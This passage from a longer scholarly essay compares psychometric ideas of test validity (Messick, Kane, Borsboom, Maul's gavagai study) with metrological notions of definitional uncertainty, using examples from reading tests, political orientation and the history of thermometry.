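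In 1989 Messick set this out in a table that separated evidence from consequences and the interpretation of scores from their use. Shepard (2016) considers the table a mistake because it encouraged people to separate what Messick wanted to unite, but agrees that researchers should validate a test for particular uses. The American professional standards of 2014 also define validity in terms of use, as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for the test's intended use (Petersen, 2024, *Validity*).

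Making an "integrated judgment" of evidence, theory and consequences is a large task, and Messick's definition doesn't specify where to begin or when to stop. Michael Kane, another specialist in educational measurement, made validation more manageable by treating it as an argument. The tester first writes down every step in the reasoning from the pupil's answers to the decision, then looks for evidence on the steps most open to doubt.

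Suppose a school excuses pupils who score 600 points on a reading test from extra reading lessons. The school assumes that the markers scored the answers correctly, which a second marker can check. It also assumes that the pupils would have done about as well on other questions of the same kind, which another version of the test would show. It assumes that pupils who can read test passages can read their textbooks, which someone can check by watching them read in class. Finally, it assumes that these pupils don't need the lessons, which it can check by following their progress. A school that used the scores only to report an average for the year group wouldn't need to check the last assumption.

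Under Kane's approach, testers can work out what evidence they need, and stronger claims need more of it. But testers choose their own claims, and one who claims only that high scorers will score well again next month needs little evidence and never has to ask whether the test measures reading. A convincing argument can also have a false conclusion, because a test may pass every check that anyone thought of and still measure something else.

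### Validity as a causal fact

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They consider evidence, usefulness and social consequences important, but not part of validity. Larroulet Philippi compares the difference between validity and validation to the difference between a true belief and a justified one. Validity corresponds to truth, and validation is the work of justifying the belief that a test is valid. Thermometers, for example, were valid before anyone could prove it, because the liquid in them expanded with heat before anyone had a good theory of heat.

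The causal definition excludes accidental correlations. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have larger feet and have had more lessons. Shoe size is therefore a valid measure of reading ability by Guilford's rule, but not by the causal definition, because differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size.

Its first condition, that the attribute exists, is more awkward because it requires psychologists to know whether general intelligence exists before they can call an intelligence test valid. Zhao objects in *Measuring the non-existent* that scientists measure constructs whose reality they doubt, and judge some instruments better than others without settling whether the constructs exist.

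Larroulet Philippi raises a problem with the second condition, which doesn't specify how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause. If scores must respond to every difference in intelligence and to nothing else, no intelligence test is valid, because tests have a limited number of questions and motivation affects the results. If any influence is enough, far too many things count as valid tests. Intelligence may slightly affect income, and income affects how often people travel for pleasure, so a survey of holiday travel would be a valid intelligence test. Borsboom and colleagues could answer that the survey is valid but very poor, since they keep validity separate from quality. That answer is consistent, but it means that a test's validity is hardly a reason to use it. Critics of a badly biased test would have to call it valid as long as the attribute had some effect on the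 scores.

### Valid for what, and on which occasion?

One compromise is to require that the attribute influence the score strongly enough, and Larroulet Philippi argues that how strong is enough depends on the purpose. For example, the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than in another. But it is a bad way to test a new antidepressant, because some of its seventeen questions are about sleep, so a sleeping pill that did nothing for depression would improve the score.

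We also can't always rank tests from less to more valid without knowing their purpose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 out of 1,000 people are depressed. Test A flags all 100, but also 360 of the 900 who are well. Test B flags only 60 of the 100 and nobody who is well. A doctor who wants to rule out depression should use A, because everyone it doesn't flag is well. A researcher who wants to recruit only depressed people should use B. One measure of causal strength is the proportion of depressed people the test flags minus the proportion of well people it flags. This is 0.6 for both tests (1 − 0.4 for A and 0.6 − 0 for B), so we can't use it to rank them.

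This is a convincing argument against a single ranking, but a weaker one against the idea that validity rests on facts about the test. That is because each test has the same two error rates whatever it is used for, and the purpose determines which of them matters more.

Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, keep the causal definition and require an influence of "sufficient strength". They also separate a test's validity potential from the realised validity of the scores it produces on a particular occasion. A reading test with high potential may still measure pupils poorly if they take it beside a noisy corridor. A researcher who cites another validation study has evidence about the test's potential, but still needs evidence about the scores from their own study.

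Sometimes the fault lies in the construct rather than in the test or the occasion. Stone (2019), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. Nineteenth-century phrenologists, who judged character from the shape of the skull, could have agreed to the millimetre on the size of a person's "organ of benevolence". Better callipers would not have helped, because there was no such organ. Stone's definition of validity depends on evidence, since it counts a measure as valid if we are sufficiently justified in believing that it tracks the construct. Larroulet Philippi replies that this defines validation rather than validity. The distinction between a bad measure and a bad construct is useful whichever definition of validity one prefers.

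### A questionnaire about nothing

Many researchers routinely validate a questionnaire by calculating its reliability, using factor analysis to see whether a few latent variables could explain the correlations among the answers, and correlating the total score with other scores. In 2017 Andrew Maul, who co-wrote *Measurement Across the Sciences*, tried these methods on questions he had deliberately made meaningless. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes Maul's three studies and repeats part of the work.

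For the first study, Maul took a scale by the psychologist Carol Dweck, whose eight items ask whether people can change how intelligent they are, and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word invented by the philosopher W. V. Quine. The instructions asked the 400 respondents to go by their gut feelings and not to look up unfamiliar words. In the second study, the items were placeholder text like that used by designers to fill a page. In the third, the items had no words, only a number and the boxes for an answer.

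| What people responded to | Reliability (alpha) | Factor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are" | 0.91 | Two related factors explained 99% of the common variance |
| "Sale mollis qualisque eum id, molestie constituto ei ius" | 0.96 | One factor explained 92% |
| "1." | 0.96 | One factor explained 98% |

By the usual standards these are excellent results. The gavagai scores also correlated 0.41 with scores on Dweck's original scale, and a statistically significant 0.09 with both agreeableness and openness. Maul concluded that we should expect good reliability and a good factor model from survey answers by default, so they are not evidence that a questionnaire measures anything.

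Part of the explanation is in the formula for alpha, the most common estimate of reliability. When all the items vary equally, *k* items with an average correlation of *r* give

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Alpha is calculated from the number of items and their average correlation, without regard to what the items mean. With eight items, an average correlation of 0.56 gives an alpha of 0.91. If everyone answered the first item at random and repeated that answer for the other seven, the average correlation and alpha would both be 1.

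Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, doubted that the gavagai scale measured nothing. Respondents try to cooperate with researchers, so each might have replaced "gavagai" with some trait and answered consistently about it. Because the items were almost interchangeable, they were bound to produce a high alpha. A high alpha from unrelated items would have been more worrying, and questionnaire developers know how much rewriting it takes to get good statistics.

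Arias and colleagues tested this by giving the gavagai items to 610 people and asking what they had taken the word to mean. About 81 per cent had given "gavagai" a meaning. For the 77 people who took it to mean intelligence, scores correlated 0.94 with the original scale. For the 109 who thought of personality, the correlation was 0.65. For the 114 who had no meaning in mind, the scale's alpha was only 0.55 and the correlation was 0.21. Most of the gavagai scale's apparent success therefore came from people who had given the word a meaning, though not all the same one. Wolf notes in *Validity and Validation* that researchers rarely report evidence that people understand survey items as intended.

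That explanation works less well when the items contain no familiar words. In a second study, 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a single-factor model fitted almost perfectly, better than it fitted seven real extroversion adjectives. A different analysis showed that the respondents fell into three groups, which the factor model had represented as one continuous trait. Some kept to the middle of the scale, some tended to reject every word, and some answered more or less at random.

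The same people also answered seven items that a researcher had chosen because they were unrelated, and these showed no common factor. Rhemtulla and colleagues were therefore right that a set of questions doesn't produce good statistics by default, and Maul's conclusion was too sweeping. Still, Maul was right that good statistics don't show that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned publishers in 1955 not to list such statistics under "validity" without a theory to interpret them.

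In *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined?*, a reply to Maul, Torres Irribarra (2017) agrees that psychologists should define their attributes more carefully and stop validating questionnaires by a fixed routine. The reply quotes Gordon Allport's 1935 remark that psychologists measured attitudes "more successfully than they are defined". Torres Irribarra mainly objects that Maul treats validation as a scholarly attempt to refute a theory and leaves out what the questionnaire is for. Schools use such surveys to hold teachers to account, and giving up a single routine for all questionnaires surely means considering how each one is used. Torres Irribarra also fears that a debate about refutation will turn into one about which fields are entitled to speak of measurement.

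The objection is fair, because the intended use helps determine what a question should mean. A school that wants to know which pupils have given up on mathematics should ask about mathematics, not about intelligence in general. But knowing the use would not have fixed the gavagai scale, because each person still had to choose what its items were about.

In a published response to commentators, Maul addressed Kane's reluctance to theorise about how attributes cause answers, given how hard it is to establish causes. He said behaviourists had made the same mistake when they let the limits of their evidence restrict their theories. Researchers could test causal theories by interviewing people about how they arrived at their answers, or by checking whether a suitable statistical model fits data collected for the purpose. Maul also borrowed from metrology the idea that definitional uncertainty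 limits the quality of any measurement result. The gavagai scale is an extreme case, because people who read "gavagai" as "intelligence" and people who read it as "personality" had both answered the questions correctly.

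## Can the two ideas be translated into each other?

Maul's borrowing from metrology was part of a larger project. In a 2018 paper, Maul and colleagues proposed a single account of measurement quality for both thermometers and questionnaires, with two requirements. A measurement is objective to the extent that its result depends only on the measurand. It is intersubjective to the extent that people in other places and at other times can interpret the result the same way.

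A measurement can meet one requirement and fail the other. An alcohol thermometer with no marks on the glass may respond only to the air temperature, but nobody else can use a note that the alcohol reached the height of somebody's thumb. The thermometer on the cold outside wall has a Celsius scale, so everyone understands "20 degrees" the same way, but the reading partly depends on the wall's temperature.

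Uncertainty about the definition of the measurand or about the instrument counts against objectivity, while uncertainty about the calibration or the unit counts against intersubjectivity. In their book, Mari and colleagues add that measuring can also threaten objectivity by changing the object. For example, a pupil who meets the hardest questions first may lose confidence and do worse on the rest.

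Psychologists have long worked on objectivity under other names, including Messick's two faults and Borsboom's causal condition. They have paid less attention to intersubjectivity, partly because psychology has no standard unit like the metre and no chain of calibrations leading back to one. If 500 points is the average score of one year's five-year-olds, and later five-year-olds read better, then 500 is no longer the average score. Average IQ scores rose in this way during the twentieth century, and Mari and colleagues treat such shifts as a source of calibration uncertainty.

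On this account, a loose definition and a wrong target are both failures of objectivity. That alone doesn't show that definitional uncertainty and construct validity can be translated into each other, because different problems can threaten objectivity.

### Matching the terms

The 2018 paper and the book suggest several equivalents between the two vocabularies. Some hold up much better than others.

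| Psychometrics | Metrology | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Precision | Good, but the numbers behave differently |
| Validity | Accuracy | Fair for the oldest meaning of validity, poor for later ones |
| Sources of construct-irrelevant variance | Influence properties | Good, though metrologists make a further distinction |
| Standard error of a person's estimated ability | Instrumental uncertainty | Partial, because it leaves out systematic error |
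| Person misfit | Definitional uncertainty | Weak, because either can occur without the other |
| Construct underrepresentation | Definitional uncertainty | Poor when the definition is clear |

Reliability and precision both describe how well repeated measurements agree. Metrologists usually express precision as a standard deviation in the units of the measurement. A reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people, so it also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a reading test has random errors with a standard deviation of 30 points. In a year group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 100, the reliability is 100²/(100² + 30²), or 0.92. In a top set whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 30, the reliability is 0.50, even though the test is equally precise in both groups.

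Accuracy is the closeness of a measured value to an accepted reference value. Mari and colleagues compare it with the early idea that a valid test gives values close to the true ones. But a thermometer with a misprinted scale can be valid in Borsboom's sense, since the air temperature causes its readings, and still be a degree out every time. Conversely, when the wall and the air are equally warm, the thermometer on the wall gives an accurate reading even though it is responding to the wall's temperature instead of the air's. Messick's kind of validity, which extends to the decisions people base on scores, has no counterpart in accuracy. Mari and colleagues concede in a footnote that validity is an "expansive concept", closely related to definitional uncertainty but overlapping with other parts of objectivity and with intersubjectivity.

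Influence properties match the sources of construct-irrelevant variance fairly well. In a mathematics test, for example, reading ability is an influence property, because pupils who misread a problem tend to get it wrong. But metrologists separate influence properties from what Mari and colleagues call affecting properties, which change the measurand itself. Heat makes an iron rod longer, so a ruler that shows a greater length on a hot day is correct. The book classes corridor noise as an affecting property, since it can make a pupil worse at understanding a text, and a marker's mistakes as an influence property. Psychometricians would call both construct-irrelevant. The distinction is useful because a school can deal with a marker's mistakes by improving the marking, but to deal with noise it has to decide which conditions the definition of reading ability refers to.

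The standard error is easiest to see in the Rasch model, which gives each pupil's estimated ability a standard error of

SE = 1 / √(ΣP(1 − P)),

where P is the pupil's chance of answering a question correctly and the sum runs over all the questions. A question that the pupil has an even chance of answering adds 0.25 to the sum. Twenty such questions give a standard error of 0.45 and eighty give 0.22. Maul and colleagues treat standard errors as evidence of instrumental uncertainty. They are evidence of only part of it, because the formula assumes that the model is right and takes no account of an influence that shifts every answer the same way. If a marker is too strict throughout, the standard error can still be small.

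### What a strange pattern of answers can tell us

Person misfit is how far someone's pattern of answers departs from what the model predicts. Suppose a test has four questions with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One pupil answers only the two easy questions correctly, and another answers only the two hard ones correctly. The Rasch model still gives both pupils an ability of 0 and the same standard error.

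A common misfit statistic compares each answer, scored 1 or 0, with its predicted probability. It squares the difference, divides by P(1 − P), and averages the results over the questions. A value near 1 is typical. The statistic is 0.25 for the pupil who got the easy questions right and 5.05 for the pupil who got the hard ones right.

Maul and colleagues suggest that misfit statistics can provide evidence of definitional uncertainty. Their reasoning is presumably that if a single number describes a pupil's answers badly, a definition that treats reading ability as a single thing may be leaving out some detail. But the poor fit could also arise because the pupil rushed the easy questions or copied the answers to the hard ones.

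A loose definition can also produce no misfit. On the gavagai scale, people with different meanings in mind could each answer all eight nearly identical items consistently, and a misfit statistic would flag none of them. The same would happen if a reading test's designers had never decided whether speed counts but happened to give everyone unlimited time. Misfit is a reason to re-examine the definition, but it doesn't measure how loose the definition is.

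### Reading ability and political orientation

Mari and colleagues find that the definition of reading comprehension ability leaves three questions open: what the ability includes (speed, for example), how it applies to someone like the blind pupil who listens to the text, and who has it. Testers usually assume that it belongs to a pupil working alone, but it could belong to a group, or to a pupil together with the resources that readers normally use. If those resources count, the test should perhaps allow internet access.

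Another question in the book is whether fluency with spelling patterns is a part of reading comprehension or a cause of it. If fluency is a part, a test that ignores it has construct underrepresentation. If it is only a cause, a test that gives marks for it directly has construct-irrelevant variance, because some pupils may recognise words quickly and still not follow the passage. Two psychometricians could agree on every fact about the test and still disagree about which fault it has, so the test's validity remains unsettled until someone decides whether the definition of comprehension includes fluency.

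The main example in the 2018 paper is political orientation, which Maul and colleagues define as how far a person's beliefs fit a conservative or a progressive ideology. They first consider choosing three people as standards for progressive, neutral and conservative, and comparing everyone else with them. Geologists rank the hardness of minerals in a similar way, by scratching them against a series of reference minerals. But nobody can directly observe which of two people is more conservative, so researchers would still need a questionnaire to make the comparison.

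Researchers who use a questionnaire to measure political orientation may think of the orientation as something in the person that causes the answers, much as warmth makes the alcohol rise in a thermometer. Psychometricians call this a reflective model. Researchers may instead use "political orientation" as a summary of the answers, which is a formative model. A standard example of a formative model is socio-economic status, which people calculate from facts such as income, education and address. Nobody supposes that this status exists separately and causes those facts.

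Maul and colleagues accept only the reflective model as a model of measurement, because a summary gives no information beyond the facts it summarises. They also doubt that political orientation is just a summary of questionnaire answers, since it is supposed to affect what people do elsewhere. But they allow a combination of the two approaches, in which researchers could measure a person's attitudes to taxation, abortion and private education, treating each attitude as a cause of answers, and then combine the measurements. This resembles finding an object's density by measuring its mass and volume.

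Combining the attitudes can add definitional uncertainty of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attitude runs from 0 (progressive) to 100 (conservative), and someone scores 80 on taxation, 20 on abortion and 50 on private education. With equal weights, the person's political orientation is 50. If taxation gets 60 per cent of the weight and the others 20 per cent each, it is 62. If abortion gets the 60 per cent, it is 38. Unless the definition gives the weights, all three answers are acceptable, and measuring the attitudes more precisely would not help to choose between them. The weights make no difference for someone who scores 50 on all three, so the same definition can leave more uncertainty about some people than about others.

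The first person's mixed views also mean different things under the two models. If one underlying orientation is supposed to cause all the answers, the combination of 80 and 20 is evidence against the model, or at least against using it for this person. If political orientation is a summary, the combination is not a problem, though an average of 50 describes it badly. Maul and colleagues observe that researchers who think of a property as made up of its parts may still fit the ordinary causal model, and so test their data against a theory they don't hold.

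### Intended and effective properties

Mari and colleagues distinguish between intended and effective properties, which seems the most promising basis for a translation. The intended property is the measurand, the property people attribute the result to. The effective property is the one the instrument actually responds to. For the pupil beside the noisy corridor, the intended property is comprehension in good conditions, and the effective property is comprehension amid noise.

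The book illustrates the pair with the GUM's sheet of uneven thickness. Besides definitions that refer to a marked point or an average, it considers an operational definition, under which the measurand is the thickness wherever and in whatever conditions the instrument is applied. The intended and effective properties are then identical, and the definitional uncertainty is zero, but the result gives no information about the sheet at another place or time. Similarly, if "harmful" were defined as whatever one particular grader marks as harmful, the grader could never be wrong, but nobody else would learn what the mark meant.

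Mari and colleagues relate the gap between the intended and effective properties to definitional uncertainty, because the gap depends on how someone defines the measurand. They also say that validity can be understood in terms of these properties, with ideal validity as "a perfect union" of the two. If both statements were exactly right, definitional uncertainty and invalidity would be the same fault. We can test this by looking at cases where only one is present.

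Suppose first that the definition is precise but the instrument measures the wrong property. The measurand is the air temperature at head height in the middle of the room at noon, which is 21 degrees. The thermometer hangs on the cold wall and shows 20. The intended and effective properties differ, but a more detailed definition would not fix this, because the error comes from the thermometer's position.

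Now suppose the definition is loose and the instrument is sound. Someone asks for "the temperature of the room", which ranges from 19 to 23 degrees, and a perfect thermometer at head height shows 21. The effective property is the temperature at that spot, one of many that the definition allows. The definitional uncertainty is large, but nothing irrelevant has affected the reading. It is hard to say what a perfect union would be here, because the definition doesn't pick out a single intended property for the effective property to match.

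A single gap therefore can't describe both faults. It is better to treat a definition as allowing a range of properties. The definitional uncertainty then depends on how widely the values of those properties are spread, and the instrument has the wrong target if it responds to a property outside the range. This would keep Mari and colleagues' two terms while allowing for more than one intended property.

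The two faults are also easy to confuse in practice, because a loose definition of the measurand makes a fault in the instrument harder to prove. The thermometer on the wall shows 20 degrees. If the measurand is the temperature at head height, comparison with a good thermometer reveals an error of one degree. If the measurand is "the temperature of the room", which can be anything from 19 to 23 degrees, the same comparison reveals no error, even though the thermometer is still responding partly to the wall.

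A possible defence of the paper's position is that the conditions of a measurement never match the definition exactly. The paper's example is an iron object whose volume is defined at 20 degrees but has to be measured at 14.5. The technician can warm the object to 20 degrees, or measure it cold and calculate a correction. A third option is to allow a range of temperatures in the definition and count the difference in volume as definitional uncertainty. This third option is often sensible for iron, because 5.5 degrees changes the volume by only about 0.02 per cent.

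The school has the same three options for the pupil by the corridor. It can move the pupil to a quiet room, estimate the effect of the noise and correct the score, or decide that "reading ability" includes reading in ordinary school conditions. The last option changes what the school is measuring. That may be reasonable if the school wants to know how pupils cope in a normal classroom, but not if it wanted to know how well they read in good conditions, because then it has loosened the definition to excuse a bad measurement.

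Construct underrepresentation causes the same difficulty. Mari and colleagues class it as a type of definitional uncertainty. Their example is a test that is supposed to cover comprehension across paragraphs but asks only about words and phrases within single sentences. The definition here is clear enough to show what the test has left out, so the test has the wrong target. It would be definitional uncertainty if the definition didn't say whether comprehension across paragraphs counts.

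### Using answers to improve the definition

If the validity of a test depends on a definition, someone has to write that definition. Katz (2022), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, argues that the standard works on validity and psychometrics offer psychologists hardly any guidance on defining a property except by reference to the test. Katz considers a definition independent of the test the first step in any measurement, and an ethical duty when people are being measured. The definition can be imperfect at first. Katz draws on the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea of epistemic iteration, in which scientists use a definition and improve it based on what they find.

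Katz looks for such improvements in the answers to a reading test, using a technique called differential item functioning. A question functions differently when people from two groups have equal ability but unequal chances of answering it correctly. Test developers normally look for such questions because they may be unfair, but Katz uses them to distinguish the property from other influences. The analysis includes mixture modelling, which can sort people into groups by their patterns of answers, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the groups beforehand.

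An invented example shows how this could help. An English passage contains the word "edifice", which Spanish speakers may recognise because it resembles *edificio*, the Spanish for "building". Suppose that, in the Rasch model, a question about the passage has a difficulty of 0 for pupils who speak Spanish at home and 1 for the others. Among pupils with an ability of 0, half of the Spanish speakers will answer correctly, compared with only 27 per cent of the others.

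The statistics show that the question works differently for the two groups, but not whether this is a fault. If reading ability includes knowing uncommon words, the Spanish speakers really are better at this part of it. If it means only following a text whose words one already knows, vocabulary is an influence property and the passage needs a different word. If the definition doesn't mention vocabulary, the test developers have found a gap in it and need to decide whether vocabulary is part of reading ability.

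Mari and colleagues describe a project that went through this process with a test of how well pupils understand variability in data. The researchers had expected pupils to learn to describe a source of variability informally before they learned to represent it with a chance device such as a spinner, but in the results the two skills were about equally difficult. After examining the questions and consulting teachers, the researchers concluded that pupils were still improving at the first skill when they began the second. They kept the two skills separate in the description of what pupils learn but placed them in the same band of the scale. Mari and colleagues regard this as a change to the definition of the property.

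This is a sensible way to develop a test, but if researchers revise the definition whenever the results disagree with it, the intended property will drift towards whatever the test responds to. The gap will close without the test improving, and the researchers will end up with something like the operational definition of the sheet's thickness. Katz insists on a definition that doesn't refer to the test, which gives some protection. In the variability project, the researchers' reasons for the change came from the classroom as well as the scores.

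### Are psychological scores measurements at all?

Translating between the two vocabularies may seem pointless if psychologists don't measure anything. The psychologist Joel Michell holds that measuring means comparing a quantity with a unit of the same kind. As Maul and colleagues describe this view, whether a property is a quantity is a fact about the world, and a property that isn't a quantity can't be measured. Length is clearly a quantity, since two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. It is much less clear that the step from 400 to 500 points of reading ability is the same size as the step from 500 to 600, or that "size" means anything here.

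Maul and colleagues reply that this requirement is too strict, because it would also exclude many accepted measurements in the physical sciences. The book traces the requirement to Euclid, for whom one magnitude measures another if it fits into the other a whole number of times. Mari and colleagues argue that this is a mathematical relation and has little to do with the practical process of finding out about an object. They also find no single condition that separates quantities from other properties.

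Both faults can occur whether or not a score counts as a measurement, so Michell's objection matters mainly for the arithmetic. Without quantities, we lose the uncertainty budget in its usual form, because squaring and adding standard deviations makes sense only if the steps on the scale are equal. Mari and colleagues accept this and suggest other measures of spread, including entropy for categories. Entropy is 0 when one label is certain. With two labels, it is about 0.47 bits when the odds are nine to one and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both are equally probable.

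Jana Uher argues in *Statistics is not measurement* that a shared label hides differences in how the sciences produce their data, which is a more serious problem for the table of equivalents. In a thermometer, a known physical process connects the air temperature to the height of the alcohol. In a questionnaire, a person reads a sentence, decides what it means and ticks "agree", which a researcher has already decided counts as 4. The standard error of the resulting score looks like a thermometer's instrumental uncertainty, but it contains no information about how the person interpreted the sentence. Anyone who treats the two as equivalent may stop asking how people interpret the questions.

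Maul and colleagues acknowledge that the social sciences differ from the physical sciences in three ways: they mostly lack shared standards, their definitions are looser, and their researchers often develop the definition and the instrument together. They consider these differences "historical and contextual rather than essential". The history of temperature gives this view some support. Physicists also once had to use instruments before they had a good definition of what those instruments measured, and the first public temperature scales came only after people had found that several thermometers substantially agreed.

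This does not adequately answer Michell, because none of the three differences is about whether reading ability or political orientation is a quantity. It also does not fully answer Uher, because people will still have to interpret the questions they answer, even if standards and definitions improve over time.

On one point, though, Mari and colleagues are closer to Uher than their shared vocabulary suggests. They conclude that a result counts as a measurement only if someone could explain how it was produced, clearly enough for others to criticise the explanation. A poor measurement can therefore qualify, even though a correct guess doesn't. By this standard, the developers of a reading score would have to explain how reading ability leads pupils to give their answers, even if a model already fits those answers.

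## Where do the two frameworks disagree?

A metrologist and a psychometrician can agree on most of the vocabulary and still give different advice about the same score. For example, two drug trials may both report an improved "quality of life", one for a drug that treats a nervous system disease and the other for a drug that treats chronic pain. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) observe in *A Theory of Measurement* that researchers include whichever parts of quality of life suit the treatment, so one trial may score mobility and the other pain.

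A metrologist would have the researchers rewrite the definition, because the trials have measured two properties under one name. Nobody can say which drug improves quality of life more until someone decides which parts of it count. A psychometrician who follows Messick or Kane would ask what the doctors want to conclude. The pain score may be a good guide to whether the painkiller works, but the psychometrician would tell the doctors not to compare it with the other trial's score. That advice takes less work to follow, but a health service that can afford only one of the drugs needs the comparison and will have to settle on a definition.

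The two frameworks also express their conclusions differently. A metrologist states a result's uncertainty in the same units as the result. Suppose a school excuses pupils who score at least 600 from extra reading lessons, and a pupil scores 610 with a standard uncertainty of 15. If errors follow a normal distribution and the school knows nothing else about the pupil, there is about a 75 per cent chance that the pupil's ability is above the threshold. A psychometrician judges whether the evidence supports using the test for this purpose. That judgement covers much more, including whether the passages resemble real textbooks, but it gives the school little help in deciding about a pupil who scores ten points above the threshold.

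Psychometricians can also report a standard error in points for that pupil's score, but it doesn't show whether the test measures reading ability. Their evidence for validity is more often correlations across many people. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, describe some of the evidence for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-item questionnaire. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores on the scale correlated 0.43 with interview ratings of how active and keen to learn they were, so the two measures shared about 18 per cent of their variance. That correlation is adequate by the standards of the field. With only 53 people, the correlation in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The correlation doesn't show how many points one person's score might be out.

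The metrologist's figure of 15 points can mislead because it looks complete but includes only the sources of uncertainty whose size someone has estimated. If the reading test has no inference questions, a psychometrician can give that as a reason for caution without knowing how many points of uncertainty it adds. In an uncertainty budget, the same omission adds nothing to the total until someone estimates its size.

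Metrologists usually deal with a loose definition by specifying more, but psychiatry shows how this can go wrong. The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the main diagnostic manual in North America, defines each disorder by a list of criteria. As Bradburn and colleagues explain, the lists are supposed to make psychiatrists agree more often, but they are less useful for research, presumably because people with the same diagnosis are ill for different reasons. Many diagnoses require a certain number of symptoms but no particular one. If a diagnosis required at least five of nine symptoms, 256 combinations would qualify, and two patients with the same diagnosis might share only one symptom.

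Someone who looked only at how much psychiatrists disagree would call the lists a success. A psychometrician would want evidence that patients with the same diagnosis share something important, such as a response to the same drug, and would change the criteria if they didn't. Changing the criteria seems the better remedy here, because a diagnosis is meant to help psychiatrists understand and treat an illness, and agreement is only a means to that. Looking for more evidence would be the wrong remedy for a reading test whose designers never decided whether speed counts, because testing more pupils wouldn't settle that question.

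Both fields take the purpose of a measurement into account. Mari and colleagues define a bad measurement as one that is not objective and intersubjective enough for its purposes. For a metrologist, the purpose determines what to measure and how much uncertainty is acceptable, but the social effects of using the result are a separate matter. Messick, by contrast, thought these effects could be evidence about the test.

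Suppose schools use a reading test to find pupils who need help, and the local authority then starts ranking schools by the results. A metrologist might see no obstacle to the ranking, because the test hasn't changed and the average for 100 pupils is more precise than one pupil's score, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points instead of 15 if the errors are independent. A follower of Messick would first revalidate the test, because teachers now have a reason to drill pupils on its question types. Roman Morawski, a measurement scientist who wrote a foreword to Mari and colleagues' book, cites Campbell's law, which holds that an indicator becomes more open to corruption the more people use it for decisions.

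If drilling students raised their scores without improving their reading, the metrologist would also object, because the test would be measuring the wrong property. The metrologist and Messick's followers disagree about whether to look for this problem in advance. For tests, it is better to look in advance, as Messick's followers do, because people react to being measured, whereas setting a target for a steel sheet's thickness does not change it.

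Finally, the two frameworks differ on shared standards. A laboratory that reports a thickness of 1.01 mm can trace the result through a chain of calibrations to the definition of the metre. Metrologists call this traceability. Most psychological tests lack such standards, and Maul and colleagues add that the existing ones are specific to particular contexts. When a pupil with 600 points moves to a school that uses a different reading test, the new school can't tell what the 600 means. A metrologist would advise the publishers to calibrate both tests against a common reference. A psychometrician might tell the school to retest the pupil with the test it has already validated for its own decisions.

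A common reference would be more useful in the long run, but any fault in it could spread to other tests. If the reference test left out inference, publishers would have a reason to drop their inference questions, because those questions would make their results disagree with the reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Leah McClimans goes further and argues that uniformity is not always the right goal for a questionnaire, because open-ended questions are often needed to learn what is relevant to the people answering.

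### How physicists came to define temperature

Thermometers once had no common standard either. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers each marked them by their own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* take the quotation from the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name.

The two frameworks also disagree about the order of work. Metrologists normally define a quantity before they design an instrument to measure it, while social scientists often work on both together. Suppose a researcher wants to measure resilience but can't yet say exactly what it is. A metrologist would advise finishing the definition first. Cronbach and Meehl would let the researcher start with a rough theory and improve both the theory and the test as results came in.

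The early makers of thermometers could not have followed the metrologist's advice. They needed a fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature, to mark on every instrument. Boiling water was an obvious candidate, but they could not check that it always boils at the same temperature without a thermometer they already trusted. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* notes that the boiling temperature can vary even at a fixed air pressure. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to bring some order to the subject, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

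The choice of liquid raised the same problem. Suppose a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one both show 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with equal divisions in between. In lukewarm water, the mercury might show 50 and the alcohol 44. We could use a theory of heat to decide which is right, but nobody could test such a theory without first choosing a thermometer.

Chang answers that scientists escaped the circle gradually. They began with thermoscopes, instruments that showed which of two things was hotter but had no numerical scale. Thermoscopes roughly agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, and people could then use them to correct that feeling. The same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermoscope shows no difference. Thermometers with numbers came next. In the nineteenth century the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers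 of the same type with one another. If their readings differed, he could tell that the type was faulty without knowing the true temperature.

Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and can correct it. NYU's notes illustrate it with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced when mixing a hot liquid with a cold one. The vessel's own temperature affected that of the mixture. Ideally the vessel would start at the mixture's temperature, but that was what Fahrenheit was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating.

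In an invented example, the liquids are at 20 and 80 degrees and would reach 40 degrees on their own. The vessel has a quarter of the total heat capacity and starts at 50 degrees, so the mixture comes to 42.5 degrees. If the vessel starts the next round at 42.5 degrees, the mixture comes to 40.6, and the round after that gives 40.2. Each round reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size, so even a bad first guess has little effect after a few rounds.

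This works because most of the heat comes from the liquids. If nearly all of it came from the vessel, each round would return almost the temperature the experimenter had chosen, and repeating the experiment would correct very little. Researchers who revise a definition and a test together run a similar risk, because they will correct a bad starting point only if the results depend on something besides their own assumptions.

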